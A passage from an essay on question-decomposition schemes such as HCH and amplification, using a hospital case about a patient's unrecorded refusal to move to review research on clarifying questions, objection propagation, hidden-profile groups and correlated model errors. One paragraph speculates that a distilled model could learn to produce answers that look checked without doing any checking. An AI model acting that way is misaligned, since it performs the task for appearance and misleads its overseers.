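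During training, one model proposed a question about a short description of an act. A second model imagined an answer that would strengthen the usual judgment of the act and another that would weaken it. Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments, then gave the probabilities that the act was bad, acceptable or good in each case. The reward was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

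JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

With logarithms to base 2, this score is 0 when both answers lead to the same judgment and 1 when the two judgments have nothing in common. Suppose that if Mr A has agreed to move, moving him has a 10% chance of being bad, 20% of being acceptable and 70% of being good. If he has not agreed, the chances of bad and good are swapped. "Has he agreed to move?" then scores 0.37. "Which day is the move?" scores 0 if the day makes no difference.

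Human raters checked whether they could think of one answer to each question that would support their first judgment and another that would reverse it. The system scored 0.44, compared with 0.37 for asking "why" and 0.34 for the same kind of model without the training. A rival method, which generated many questions and picked the one with the highest divergence, reversed Delphi's judgment more often (33% of the time, against 25%) but scored only 0.35 with people. A question's effect on a model's judgment is therefore an imperfect guide to what would change a person's mind.

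Answerer 1 could not apply this test to the hospital's verdict, because it doesn't know the hospital has to reach one. It could apply the test to its own question, and would find that Mr A's willingness affects how well the home would suit him. But the same test would lead it to drop the question about promises, which make no difference to the quality of care. Only someone who knows what the hospital is deciding can see that the answers to both questions could change the outcome.

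### Whether models ask or answer anyway

Models that can ask for more information may not do so. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, had nine models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one experiment, the models were told only each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When the researchers offered "I need more information" as a possible answer, the models rarely chose it. They may have assumed they were meant to decide on those three facts alone, which is reasonable in a test but would be worrying in a hospital.

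*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested separately whether models recognise ambiguous questions and whether they act on the ambiguity. It gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models often identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, they nearly always answered. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and adding relevant Wikipedia passages lowered the rate further. A care assessment may have the same effect on answerer 1 by making the question look answerable.

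Explicitly asking what information is missing helps, but not always enough. In their 2025 experiments, Kilov and colleagues also asked people and models what further information would help them judge each story. On the published stories, judges preferred the answers of four of the six models to the public's, but only 54% to 55% of the time. On the new stories, only Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the public, although it had done worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Evidently, a model can do better than the public at one of these tasks and worse at the other. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports that reasoning models asked for missing information in only about half of incomplete mathematics problems, even when the prompt explicitly encouraged them to ask. When they did ask, they mostly asked for the right information.

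The most demanding test is *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026). They took 300 software and database tasks, removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each, and gave models a tool for asking a simulated person questions. One task used the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

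These pass rates understate how good the models are at asking, because solving a task required closing every gap. A model with an independent 60% chance of finding each gap would find all four in only 13% of tasks with four gaps. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the database tasks and didn't let it explore the databases, the share of gaps it closed fell from 61% to 11%. This result is more relevant to Mr A, because answerers in a tree are also cut off from most of the surroundings that would show them what is missing. They are at a further disadvantage because they can do their task correctly without closing the gaps.

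Models are better at rejecting a false claim than at asking about an absent fact. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed important details from 400 questions and added confident false claims to another 400. Before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 obtained all the missing details in about 12% of cases, but they corrected all the false claims in 75% and 60% respectively. The hospital's question contains no false claim. If it had included the claim "Mr A has agreed to move", an answerer who had seen his refusal could have contradicted it.

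Training can change this behaviour. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a small model for asking about missing details and penalised it for answering too early or asking irrelevant questions. The share of cases in which it obtained every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%, while the share in which it asked a needless question rose from 0.3% to 3%. A version trained on false claims obtained every missing detail in 81% of cases but asked a needless question in 14%. On another benchmark, the first model answered only 62.5% of clear requests directly, while the untrained model answered all of them directly. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, and found that practice on database tasks helped with software tasks and vice versa.

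Both training methods need a list of what is missing. For moral questions, researchers could get one by deliberately leaving information out of case files, as in the experiment proposed earlier. They would have to include complete questions too, or the answerers might learn that something is always missing.

An easier step is to explicitly offer answerers an alternative to answering. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that they could not finish without outside help, for instance because a folder was read-only. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human reduced the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, though some models did not use it. Answerer 1 never runs into an obstacle as those agents did, so the tool might help it less.

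### Whether anyone below can find the missing question

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that a tree can correct a badly conveyed question. In an online exchange with Joe Collman, who also works on AI safety, he argued that bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them mean well and a great deal of information flows upward. This happens even when a bureaucracy's whole purpose is to help one person at the top decide. He thinks the main cause is that good ways of splitting a problem are rare and hard to find.

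Wentworth argues that if the person at the top fails to convey what they want, nobody below can correct the mistake, because only that person knows what they meant. A question written in English is already an imperfect stand-in for the real one. He notes that staff at software companies can end up solving the wrong problem even when their boss explains the entire problem without splitting it up.

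Copies of HCH could work out which questions the person at the top should ask. Wentworth asks why their list would contain all the important ones. If they get it by asking further copies, the chain has to end with someone, who could also have missed something. Watching the system wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people who don't know the right questions can't tell that nobody is asking them. He concludes that if the designers can't say in advance what the people in the tree must do, they shouldn't expect those people to work it out with HCH's help. He admits that the same argument applies to anyone's private reasoning, but there people have no better option.

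Collman replied that, for a capable and cautious H, this mostly shows that HCH would be wasteful. It could spend more than 99% of its time on checking, much as scientists criticise one another's work. He would not split a complex question straight away, and would have people ask about ambiguity and misunderstanding at every step. His H was a hand-picked team with good tools, and its copies would share the same values, unlike the staff of a bureaucracy. He agreed that such a team must do a long list of things that nobody has written down, but said this is why the system includes humans. If designers could write the list, they probably wouldn't need the humans. He saw no strong reason to expect HCH to give a wrong answer rather than admit its limits and offer some useful suggestions.

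The disagreement was about whether such a team, given a couple of weeks and access to HCH, would find what it needed. Collman was "pretty confident" that it would. He was less sure about practical versions of amplification, which don't have the resources for such elaborate checks.

Wentworth's argument about the top is strongest when the hospital's aim is in doubt, because only the hospital knows whether it wants a free bed by Friday or the right decision for both patients. The argument is weaker for the refusal, which is a fact about Mr A, because answerer 1 has evidence of it that the decomposer may not have read. Answerers can therefore show that a question is incomplete, even though only someone above them can change it. The promise fits Wentworth's argument better, since no answerer has any evidence of it.

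The regress is less damaging than it sounds. Let L be a list of things to ask about, and R(L) the list that a person would write after reading L. Copies can start with an empty list and keep extending it until L = R(L), when nobody has anything to add. Each round can add whatever the earlier entries call to mind. "His family" might lead someone to ask who visits Mr A, then when his sister is coming, and then whether anyone has told him that he can stay until she arrives. Wentworth is right that the final list may still be incomplete, but the hospital only needs a better list than the one its decomposer started with.

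He is also right that the hospital can't tell from its three good answers that it forgot something. But researchers can deliberately leave out considerations they know about and measure how often a tree catches omissions of that kind. They can't do this for considerations nobody has ever thought of, but people have already thought of refusals and promises.

Asking about ambiguity, as Collman proposes, would not uncover the refusal, because "Would the home care for Mr A better than the ward does?" is a clear question. Answerers would also have to ask what it leaves out. Somebody also has to notice a tree's limits before its answer can include them. The hospital's verdict is wrong even though each of its answerers is justifiably confident.

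In the tests, models often answered when they should have asked, which is evidence against expecting trees built from current models to admit their limits. The tests are weaker evidence about HCH, because Collman was describing careful people who check everything, while the models worked alone without such a routine. Ought's experience slightly favours Wentworth, because its own staff struggled to find good strategies, though they were not a hand-picked team with unlimited help.

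Collman's checks also make the tree grow quickly. If every question leads to three subquestions, and each of those comes with a check that can be split in the same way, the third level of the tree has 6³ = 216 questions instead of 3³ = 27. This makes no difference to an ideal HCH, but Ought's participants couldn't finish a tree with 42 subquestions. Collman points out that distillation avoids the exponential growth, so that checking only multiplies the human time needed for training by a constant. That assumes the distilled model learns to check. A model trained only on final answers may learn to produce answers that sound like those of a tree that checked its questions, without learning to check questions itself.

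Even a well-aimed challenge from answerer 1 achieves nothing if its parent leaves it out when writing the next answer up.

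## Sending objections back up the tree

In the hospital's small tree, answerer 1 replies directly to the decomposer who reaches the verdict, but in a larger tree its objection would have further to go. Suppose a regional health authority asks which patients its hospitals should move to nursing homes this week, and tells them to compare care, need and cost. Each hospital asks its departments, each department asks its wards, and each ward asks a decomposer about each patient. Mr A's decomposer sends answerer 1 the same question about care as before. To reach the authority at the root, answerer 1's objection now has to pass through four people: Mr A's decomposer and whoever answers for his ward, department and hospital. Any of them could help Mr A by asking what he wants, but only the authority can correct the instruction for every patient.

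### When the answer is the only channel

In plain HCH, a parent sees only the answer that an answerer returns. Answerer 1 can object only by writing the objection into its reply, and each parent then has to copy it into its own reply.

Let f be the probability that answerer 1 flags the trace, p the probability that each parent passes the flag on, and d the number of parents in between. With invented values of 0.6, 0.8 and 4, the probability that the flag reaches the root is

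f × pᵈ = 0.6 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.25

The authority hears of the problem a quarter of the time, even though each parent passes on four flags in five (p = 0.8). Raising p to 0.95 would nearly double the authority's chance of hearing of it, to 49%.

The formula treats the parents' decisions as independent, but copies of one person would tend to keep or drop the same flags. If all four always made the same decision, the flag would reach the root 48% of the time. When they dropped it, raising it again elsewhere in the tree wouldn't help, because other copies would drop it too.

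False objections move up the tree the same way. If the tree has 1,000 answerers and each raises a false objection 2% of the time, there will be about 20 false objections alongside the true one. Parents who can't tell true objections from false ones will pass about 8 of the 20 up to the root.

Even a careful parent may drop a true objection, because a good answer can leave out what the next person needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example that works like the two dates in Mr A's file. One agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, so exchanging these estimates tells them nothing, whereas naming the connectors settles the question. Chu and Shen measure the damage as

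loss = R(reports) − R(facts)

where R is the lowest average prediction error that anyone could achieve with that information. For the connectors, the loss is one bit, which is the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. In a test with more complicated orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and forwarding the underlying specifications gave it in all 60.

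"Yes, somewhat better" is a report of this kind. The authority could require every reply to include the facts behind it, but the nurse's line is not one of those facts. For that line to be included, Answerer 1 would have to include facts it hadn't used.

### Follow-up messages

Ought's taxonomy adds a way for a parent to write to the same answerer more than once, an idea from a version of the scheme called strong HCH. When the parent creates an answerer, it receives a pointer to it, such as @1. If the parent then sends a message to @1, it receives a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the answerer as it stands after that exchange. The parent can keep writing to either version, and can also include a pointer in a message to someone else.

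Suppose answerer 1 mentions that Mr A asks every day when he can go home. Answerer 1's decomposer could now write back to ask whether anything else in the assessment suggests that Mr A hasn't agreed to the move. It could also attach a pointer to answerer 1 when it replies to the ward. If every parent did this, someone at the root could question answerer 1 directly instead of relying on what four people had chosen to repeat.

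Someone higher in the tree still has to ask a follow-up question, and a parent who is satisfied with "somewhat better" has no reason to ask one. An answerer with a pointer to its parent could start the exchange itself. Ought mentions an answerer asking its parent which unit of measurement would be most useful. Answerer 1 could likewise ask whether Mr A has agreed, and only a careless reply from the decomposer would then stop the objection.

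Nobody can save a real worker's state of mind and return to it later, so Ought proposed giving each message to a different worker, who reads the notes in the workspace. If the first reader of the assessment felt uneasy about Mr A but didn't write it down, the person who answers the follow-up won't know about it.

In Chu and Shen's experiments, asking helped when the information was too long to send in one message. One agent had a manual of 16 or 64 service decisions, and another had the error code that determined which decision was needed. With short messages, the pair got 74 of 100 cases right when the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, and all 100 when the other agent asked first by sending the code. The advantage disappeared when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit into one message. A third model, Gemma, did slightly worse with asking because it left the error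 code out of 32 of its 50 queries.

Mr A's decomposer has no error code to send, because it hasn't detected that anything about his wishes is missing. It could still ask every answerer an open question, such as "What in your papers did my question not cover?" This would take one extra message per answerer and give answerer 1 an obvious place to report the nurse's line.

### Inspecting the tree

Ought's taxonomy also includes a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data, which a worker can give to other answerers to examine. If the data include a worker's ancestors (its parent, its parent's parent and so on to the root), answerer 1 can examine the part of the tree above it as well as the part below.

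It would then find that the question about care is part of a decision about moving Mr A, and that nobody has asked what he wants. Knowing about the decision would give it a reason to suggest checking for a promise. It would also learn that the authority wants the beds back, which it did not know while isolated.

Even if answerer 1 can read its ancestors' questions, it can't edit them. It still has to put the objection in its reply, and the same four parents can still drop it. A worker at the root could inspect the tree from above for objections that never arrived, but only if it decides to look.

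Ought had doubts about whether such an inspection would work. A tree of 1,000 answers is too large for one worker to read, so the workers would have to examine it in pieces. They would then face the same difficulty that made the original question hard. A system that could reason well about large computations could repair its own thinking, but it may need those repairs before it can reason that well.

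The worry is less serious for checks that look for dropped objections. To find one, a worker needs only a single reply and the answer that the parent wrote after reading it. About 1,000 such comparisons would cover the tree, and nobody would need to understand the whole. If these comparisons recovered half of the flags that each parent dropped, p would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and the true objection would reach the root 39% of the time instead of 25%. Finding a consideration that no reply mentions is much harder to do piece by piece. To notice that no question concerns patients' wishes, an inspector would have to know that such a question belongs there, which is what the authority overlooked.

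### Workspaces that stay open

In the schemes so far, a worker is finished after sending an answer up the tree. Ought's remedy is to keep every workspace open. The tree can start with empty answers, and workers return to each workspace to either make a small improvement or pass. If a worker changes an answer, the system marks the parent's workspace as stale, so someone has to look at it again. If a worker rewords a subquestion, the system marks the workspace for that subquestion as stale.

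For Mr A, this could work as follows.

1. A worker rereads the care assessment and adds the nurse's line to answerer 1's reply. The system marks his decomposer's workspace as stale.
2. Another worker opens that workspace and adds a subquestion about what Mr A wants. The reply is that he refuses to go.
3. The decomposer's workspace is stale again. A worker changes its answer and rewords the care question to ask about a man who doesn't want to live in the home, so answerer 1's workspace becomes stale too.
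4. The changed answer marks the ward's workspace, and so on up to the authority's.

An objection can therefore change the split at the root even after the authority has reached a verdict. It goes no further up the tree if a worker opens a stale workspace and leaves the answer unchanged, because the workspaces above are then not marked stale. Marks also don't spread sideways, so although the refusal affects how much the freed bed should count, answerer 2's workspace stays unmarked until somebody rewords its question.

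The system also has to choose which workspace to open next, since each worker sees only one. Opening only the workspaces marked stale would save work, but it would skip answerer 1's, which hasn't been marked because the care assessment hasn't changed and the first reader missed its significance. Ought suggested that it may be enough to loop over all the workspaces repeatedly. At 15 minutes each, one pass through 1,000 workspaces takes 250 hours of work. If the loop runs from the top down, each pass carries a correction up only one level, so it would take five more passes after the one in which somebody spotted the nurse's line. A loop from the bottom up could carry the correction all the way in a single pass.

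Even with open workspaces, nobody in the tree can talk to Mr A, because Ought's basic schemes treat the question as complete and send nothing to the outside world except the final answer. One proposed extension reruns the tree whenever it returns something. The authority's tree could return "Ask Mr A whether he agrees to move", someone would ask him, and the next run would include his reply. The stale marks would limit the extra work to the parts of the tree that depend on that reply.

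### Thresholds, summaries and direct lines

If parents lose so many objections, answerers could send them straight to the root. The figures below continue the invented example. In the second row, parents have some ability to recognise false objections. In the last row, answerers object only when they are more confident, which halves the flags on true traces and removes nine in ten of the false ones.

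| Route | Chance that the true objection reaches the root | False objections that reach the root |
|---|---|---|
| Through four parents who treat all objections alike | 25% | 8 |
| Through four parents who each pass on 80% of true objections and 50% of false ones | 25% | 1 |
| Straight to the root | 60% | 20 |
| Straight to the root, with a higher threshold | 30% | 2 |

If parents filter objections without regard to whether they are true, the root has fewer to read, but about 3% of those it reads are still true. Parents are useful as filters only if they can tell true objections from false ones, and Mr A's decomposer may be better placed than the authority to judge an objection about him.

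For a tree of this size, a direct line with no threshold looks best. At ten minutes each, one person could check 20 false objections in half a working day. A million answerers would produce 20,000 false objections, which would take over 3,000 hours to check. Filtering would cut that to about 200 hours but would lose more true objections.

Ought had a different reason to avoid direct lines. It wanted to describe each worker's job simply, as returning whatever would most help the parent. If an answerer can affect distant parts of the tree without going through its parent, the job is harder to define. Answerer 1 might have to help a decomposer who wants a comparison of care and also warn an authority it knows nothing about.

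Summaries are a compromise. Suppose 100 care assessments mention patients who ask to go home, and answerers flag 60 of those assessments. From a summary, the authority could learn that 60 patients may not have agreed to move, which would stand out among 20 unrelated false alarms. But the doctor's promise to Mr A concerns only one patient, so a summary that keeps only common objections would omit it.

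It isn't obvious what a summary should keep. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), which examines the memory of groups of language models, concludes that neither rarity nor relevance is a safe default. It recommends balancing the evidence fairly between the options, and warns against counting how many agents state a fact as evidence for it when their sources aren't independent. If sixty copies of one answerer worry about the same sentence, their worries aren't separate pieces of evidence in the way that care assessments of sixty patients are.

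### What groups do with facts that only one member knows

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied a similar problem using hidden-profile tasks, in which the best option becomes clear only when a group's members combine what they know. In an example from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, while candidate B has three good points and six bad ones. All three judges know A's bad points and B's good points. Each judge also knows two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones that the others don't. So each judge sees a better case for B, though together they have the facts to choose A.

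In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups discuss candidates in a simulated political caucus. When all members had all the information, they chose the best candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the information was spread among them, groups often failed to pool it. Stasser and Titus proposed that facts members already share and facts that support their existing preferences tend to dominate discussion.

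Arithmetic explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all three members comes up about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time.

The effect has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information, as reported in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Consilience* (2026) draws on the same analysis and on recent work with language models to argue that adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

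A facilitator can help a group find the right answer without knowing it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three people a hiring task in which each member's information pointed to a different candidate. In some groups, a language model that did not know the facts about the candidates followed the chat and sometimes summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak or argued for an alternative. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of those with one, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

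Better use of information may account for only part of that gain. The researchers counted a group as correct only if its members were unanimous, and the groups with a facilitator were much more likely to agree. Of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7. The average was 2.3 when the model wrote to the whole group. It was 1.9 when the model wrote to members privately, which was not a statistically significant improvement over having no facilitator.

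Li and colleagues, whose agents had to work out that the bridge to West City was unsafe, also tested several remedies. They used 18 tasks, groups of four agents, and models that are now old.

| What the researchers changed | Correct, GPT-4.1 | Correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarised the disclosed facts in each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents shared one or two facts each and a reason to doubt the favourite | 80.0% | 72.7% |
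| Agents disclosed everything they knew at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reason well from the facts once an agent had mentioned them. A summary helped GPT-4.1 much less, because the summary could include only what agents had already disclosed. In separate tests with GPT-4.1, discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

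Disclosing everything would defeat the purpose of splitting a question, but the third row suggests a less demanding rule for a tree. Every reply could include one or two facts from the slice that the answer didn't use. Answerer 1 might then send up the nurse's line. But it would have less information to guide its choice than Li and colleagues' agents, who knew what decision they had to make and could judge which facts mattered. The rule also wouldn't help with the promise, because a hidden profile is solvable only when each missing fact is known to at least one member.

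### Subagents that ask for new instructions

Some recent agent systems have a formal route for objections. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an orchestrator divides up the work and gives each subagent a goal, context, tools and a step limit. A subagent can pause at any point and send the orchestrator a message describing its progress, the changes it wants and the evidence for them. The orchestrator can change any of the four things it assigned, and the subagent then continues with its memory intact.

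In one example, a subagent had to find the estimate of Greenland's 2020 population that Wikipedia gave on 1 January 2021. Its searches kept returning later figures. It asked for access to old versions of the page, and the orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and instructions for retrieving those versions. The subagent found the figure, 56,081, and the system correctly answered 56,000.

Feng and colleagues compared the system with seven others on research questions (GAIA), assistant tasks in which circumstances change partway through (GAIA2) and software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified). Averaged over three models, its relative improvement over the best of the others was 9.1%. Most of the gain came from GAIA2, where the average relative improvement was about 20%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, success on GAIA2 rose from 44.5% to 55.5%. On software repairs, the system scored one percentage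 point higher than the best of the others with each model. Objections are evidently most useful when the original instructions go out of date.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On GAIA2, success fell by 10.2 points when the orchestrator could no longer change a subagent's goal, a larger drop than when it couldn't change the context, tools or step limit. The evidence was the most important of the three parts of a message. This is a reason for answerer 1 to quote the nurse's line instead of reporting only that "the patient's wishes may matter". Checking on subagents at fixed intervals worked less well overall than letting them decide when to interrupt. Frequent checks helped when circumstances changed but could disrupt the rest of the work.

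An objection can also improve the next split. Feng and colleagues trained a small orchestrator on its subagents' requests. A model first judged whether each request exposed a fault in the original instructions or something the orchestrator couldn't have foreseen, such as a user changing their mind. Training raised the orchestrator's success on GAIA2 from 43.8% to 49.2%, but only to 46.1% without the lessons from these requests. A decomposer trained this way might learn to ask about patients' wishes before any answerer objected.

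But it would need objections to learn from. The subagents are instructed to consider asking for changes when they meet an obstacle they can't resolve themselves, such as an ambiguous task or a missing tool, but Answerer 1 doesn't meet one.

### Errors where the answers meet

A parent that receives an objection can still mishandle it when combining the answers. Santos (2026) studied this step in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, using 40 invented tax cases, each run five times. Every case needed five decisions: what kind of goods or services the invoice covered, which country's VAT rules applied, what the rate was, whether an exemption applied, and whether the seller charged the tax or the buyer accounted for it. The last decision depended on all the others. Santos kept the tools and checks the same and varied only the number of workers.

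| Workers | Correct | Wrong runs | First error in choosing the country | First error in the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 56 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 83% | 34 | 0 | 19 |
| 3 | 83% | 34 | 7 | 17 |
| 5 | 77% | 46 | 6 | 39 |

With five workers, the first error came at the final decision in 39 of the 46 wrong runs. That was about twice as many as with two or three workers, where the last worker also looked up the rate and checked for exemptions. The last of the five had to combine records that other workers had produced, much as Mr A's decomposer has to combine three replies. But a single worker who did everything also made 33 of its 56 first errors at the final decision, so that decision was hard even when the work wasn't split. The study's 40 cases were too few to establish that two or three workers were better than five.

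Santos also planted one wrong record that had the right format and cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell to 31% with five workers and about 40% with one. The automatic checks covered format and consistency, so the record usually passed. Systems with an orchestrator later replaced it in about 78% of cases, but most of their final answers were still wrong. Santos points out that the replacement could also be wrong, and that other workers had sometimes used the planted record before the system replaced it. Stale marks address the second problem, because when a record changes, they prompt people to revisit the answers that depended on it.

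No worker in the VAT system could object to its task. The orchestrator was a fixed program that reran a subtask when the subtask's output failed a check. In Mr A's case, all three replies would pass.

A fact can also get lost when nobody passes it on. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single agent loses track of things while working through nested goals. In a hypothetical example, an agent reviewing a company's software subscriptions notices, while collecting usage figures, that most of the activity on one tool comes from automated accounts. It then includes only human logins in the comparison, so the tool looks unneeded despite its heavy use.

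In a real case they also observed, a model preparing a market report discarded spreadsheet cells because they contained formulas rather than numbers, though the report needed the values that the formulas produced. After training on 363 long office tasks, the model reopened the workbook and read the calculated values. These examples don't show how often such losses happen, because the researchers looked only at tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed. But the original model had both the report's purpose and the cells, and still left the cells out, so giving answerer 1 the hospital's question would not guarantee that the nurse's line survived.

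### What an objection can change at the top

These systems differ in how far up a correction can go.

| System | What an objection can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HCH | Subquestions that a parent has yet to ask | The root question and answers already returned |
| Open workspaces | The split and the answer at any level | The root question |
| Reruns with new information | What the tree knows, including the asker's reply to a question | Nothing, if the asker agrees to change the question |
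| Hidden-profile groups | The group's choice | The list of options |
| Proactive orchestration | A subagent's goal, context, tools and step limit | The user's goal |
| The VAT system | Nothing, though the system repeats failed subtasks | The five subtasks and their order |
| The office agent | Its own plan | The user's request |

The authority asked which patients to move. A good answer would take the patients' wishes into account, so the authority can correct the omission by changing how it splits the question. Open workspaces would be enough for this, and so would plain HCH if the objection arrived before the authority gave its verdict. An orchestrator like the one Feng and colleagues built could also add a task about patients' wishes, though they tested revisions to subtasks, not omissions at the top.

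If the authority had asked how to free 200 beds by Friday, adding a subquestion would help less, because answerers would treat a refusal as an obstacle to that aim. The question would have to change, and Feng and colleagues' orchestrator has no action for changing it. It can delegate work, revise or stop a subagent, or finish with an answer. It could include an objection in that answer, but its design doesn't require the user to reply.

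Rerunning the tree allows for a reply. The tree could return "Should the hospitals free the beds by Friday even if patients refuse to leave?" and use the authority's response in the next run. Ought described this method for conversations with a user and did not test it on questions with a wrong aim. The method also needs an answerer or parent to recognise that the aim is wrong, but everyone below the authority has been working to free the beds by Friday.

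## Framing the root question several times

An answerer who notices a missing consideration depends on everyone above them to pass the objection on. The person at the root could reduce that dependence by having several teams split the question independently, or by having someone read a whole case and look for what the subquestions left out.

In his exchange with Wentworth, Collman suggested using several teams so that work on a complex question would not depend on how one person first split it. The person at the top would pass the question unaltered to something like a scientific community. Many teams would approach it in different ways, while others criticised their work or judged which approaches looked promising. Collman had unlimited HCH in mind, but would do something similar on a smaller scale in practical amplification.

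If five teams received the hospital's question about Mr A, one might start with beds and costs, as the original decomposer did. Another might start by asking whom the move affects and what they want, and would then learn that he refuses to go.

Wentworth replied that all the teams would still be working from the same sentence, which already expresses imperfectly what the asker cares about. He considers distinguishing the sentence from the concern behind it a central skill in his own research. For example, someone formalising "knowledge" can easily produce a definition that fits the word but not the idea they had in mind.

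How much this matters depends on what is wrong with the sentence. "Should the hospital move Mr A this week to free the bed?" draws attention to the bed, but any team can still ask about his wishes. If the hospital asked how to free the bed by Friday, all five teams would look for ways to get him out. As a partial remedy, each team could write back, before starting, what it thinks the hospital wants. The hospital would learn that its wording is unclear if the five replies differed, but it would learn less if they were identical, since every team may have accepted the same wrong aim.

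### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose each team has a 30% chance of omitting a particular consideration. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all n teams omit it is 0.3ⁿ.

Now suppose that one time in ten the consideration is a shared blind spot, meaning that all the teams miss it together. For each team's overall rate to stay at 30%, its chance q of omitting the consideration the rest of the time must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9q = 0.3, so q = 2/9. The chance that all n teams omit it is then

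0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)ⁿ

| Teams | All omit it, independent omissions | All omit it, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.00% |

If the teams share a blind spot, a second and third team are still well worth adding, but later ones add almost nothing. Testing the teams one at a time would not show which column applies, because in both columns each team omits the consideration 30% of the time.

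The difference also affects how far the hospital should trust teams that agree. Suppose one patient in five refuses to move, and any team that asks about the patient's wishes learns of the refusal and objects. If all five teams approve the move, the chance that the patient is refusing is about 1 in 1,600 if the teams' omissions are independent and 1 in 41 if the teams share the blind spot. A hospital that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 40.

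These figures assume that one team is enough to put the consideration on the list. If the hospital kept only considerations that most of the five teams raised, it would lose this one 16% of the time, even if the teams' omissions were independent. It should therefore collect the teams' questions instead of counting their verdicts. If four teams approve the move and the fifth reports that Mr A refuses to go, somebody can ask him.

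This partly answers another of Wentworth's objections. He argues that people who know too little about a subject to tell real experts from impressive fakes can't solve the problem by delegating, because they also can't tell whose advice about experts to trust. The hospital can check whether Mr A refuses without knowing which team is best, but it needs good judgment to decide how much his refusal should count.

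### How similar the errors are

In HCH, the teams would consist of copies of Hugh, and five copies with the same instructions would tend to split a question in the same way. If Hugh doesn't think of promises when he thinks about hospital beds, his copies won't either. In the extreme case, all five omit a consideration whenever one does, so the chance that all five omit it stays at 30%.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. In the blind-spot example, the correlation r between two teams' omissions is 0.26. For other values of r, the level below which more teams can't push the risk is

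floor = 0.3r / (0.7 + 0.3r)

This gives 4% to 11% for the human range and 25% for a correlation of 0.77. The comparison is loose, because an inaccurate forecast is not an omission. The same correlation could also arise if some considerations are harder to notice than others, in which case extra teams would keep helping a little. But even a group of different people may share a substantial blind spot.

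*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor mathematically for groups of language models. The most accurate models would make the best group if their errors were independent, but because the errors are correlated, a more varied group with lower average accuracy can do better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors if they are accurate, or share a developer or base architecture. A hospital that chose the five most accurate models to frame its question might therefore get less variety than it expected.

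In a test on Colombian law, models often made the same mistakes, but at least one model was usually right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but lucky guesses inflate that figure, and the vote could not identify which model was right. The hospital is in a better position when a minority of its teams raises a consideration, because it can often check the facts.

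### Different people, models and moral theories

Different people can add facts as well as ways of thinking. Mr A's sister may know about the doctor's promise because he told her, and the doctor certainly knows. Either would probably raise it at once, while a hundred copies of Hugh could at best ask whether there was a promise.

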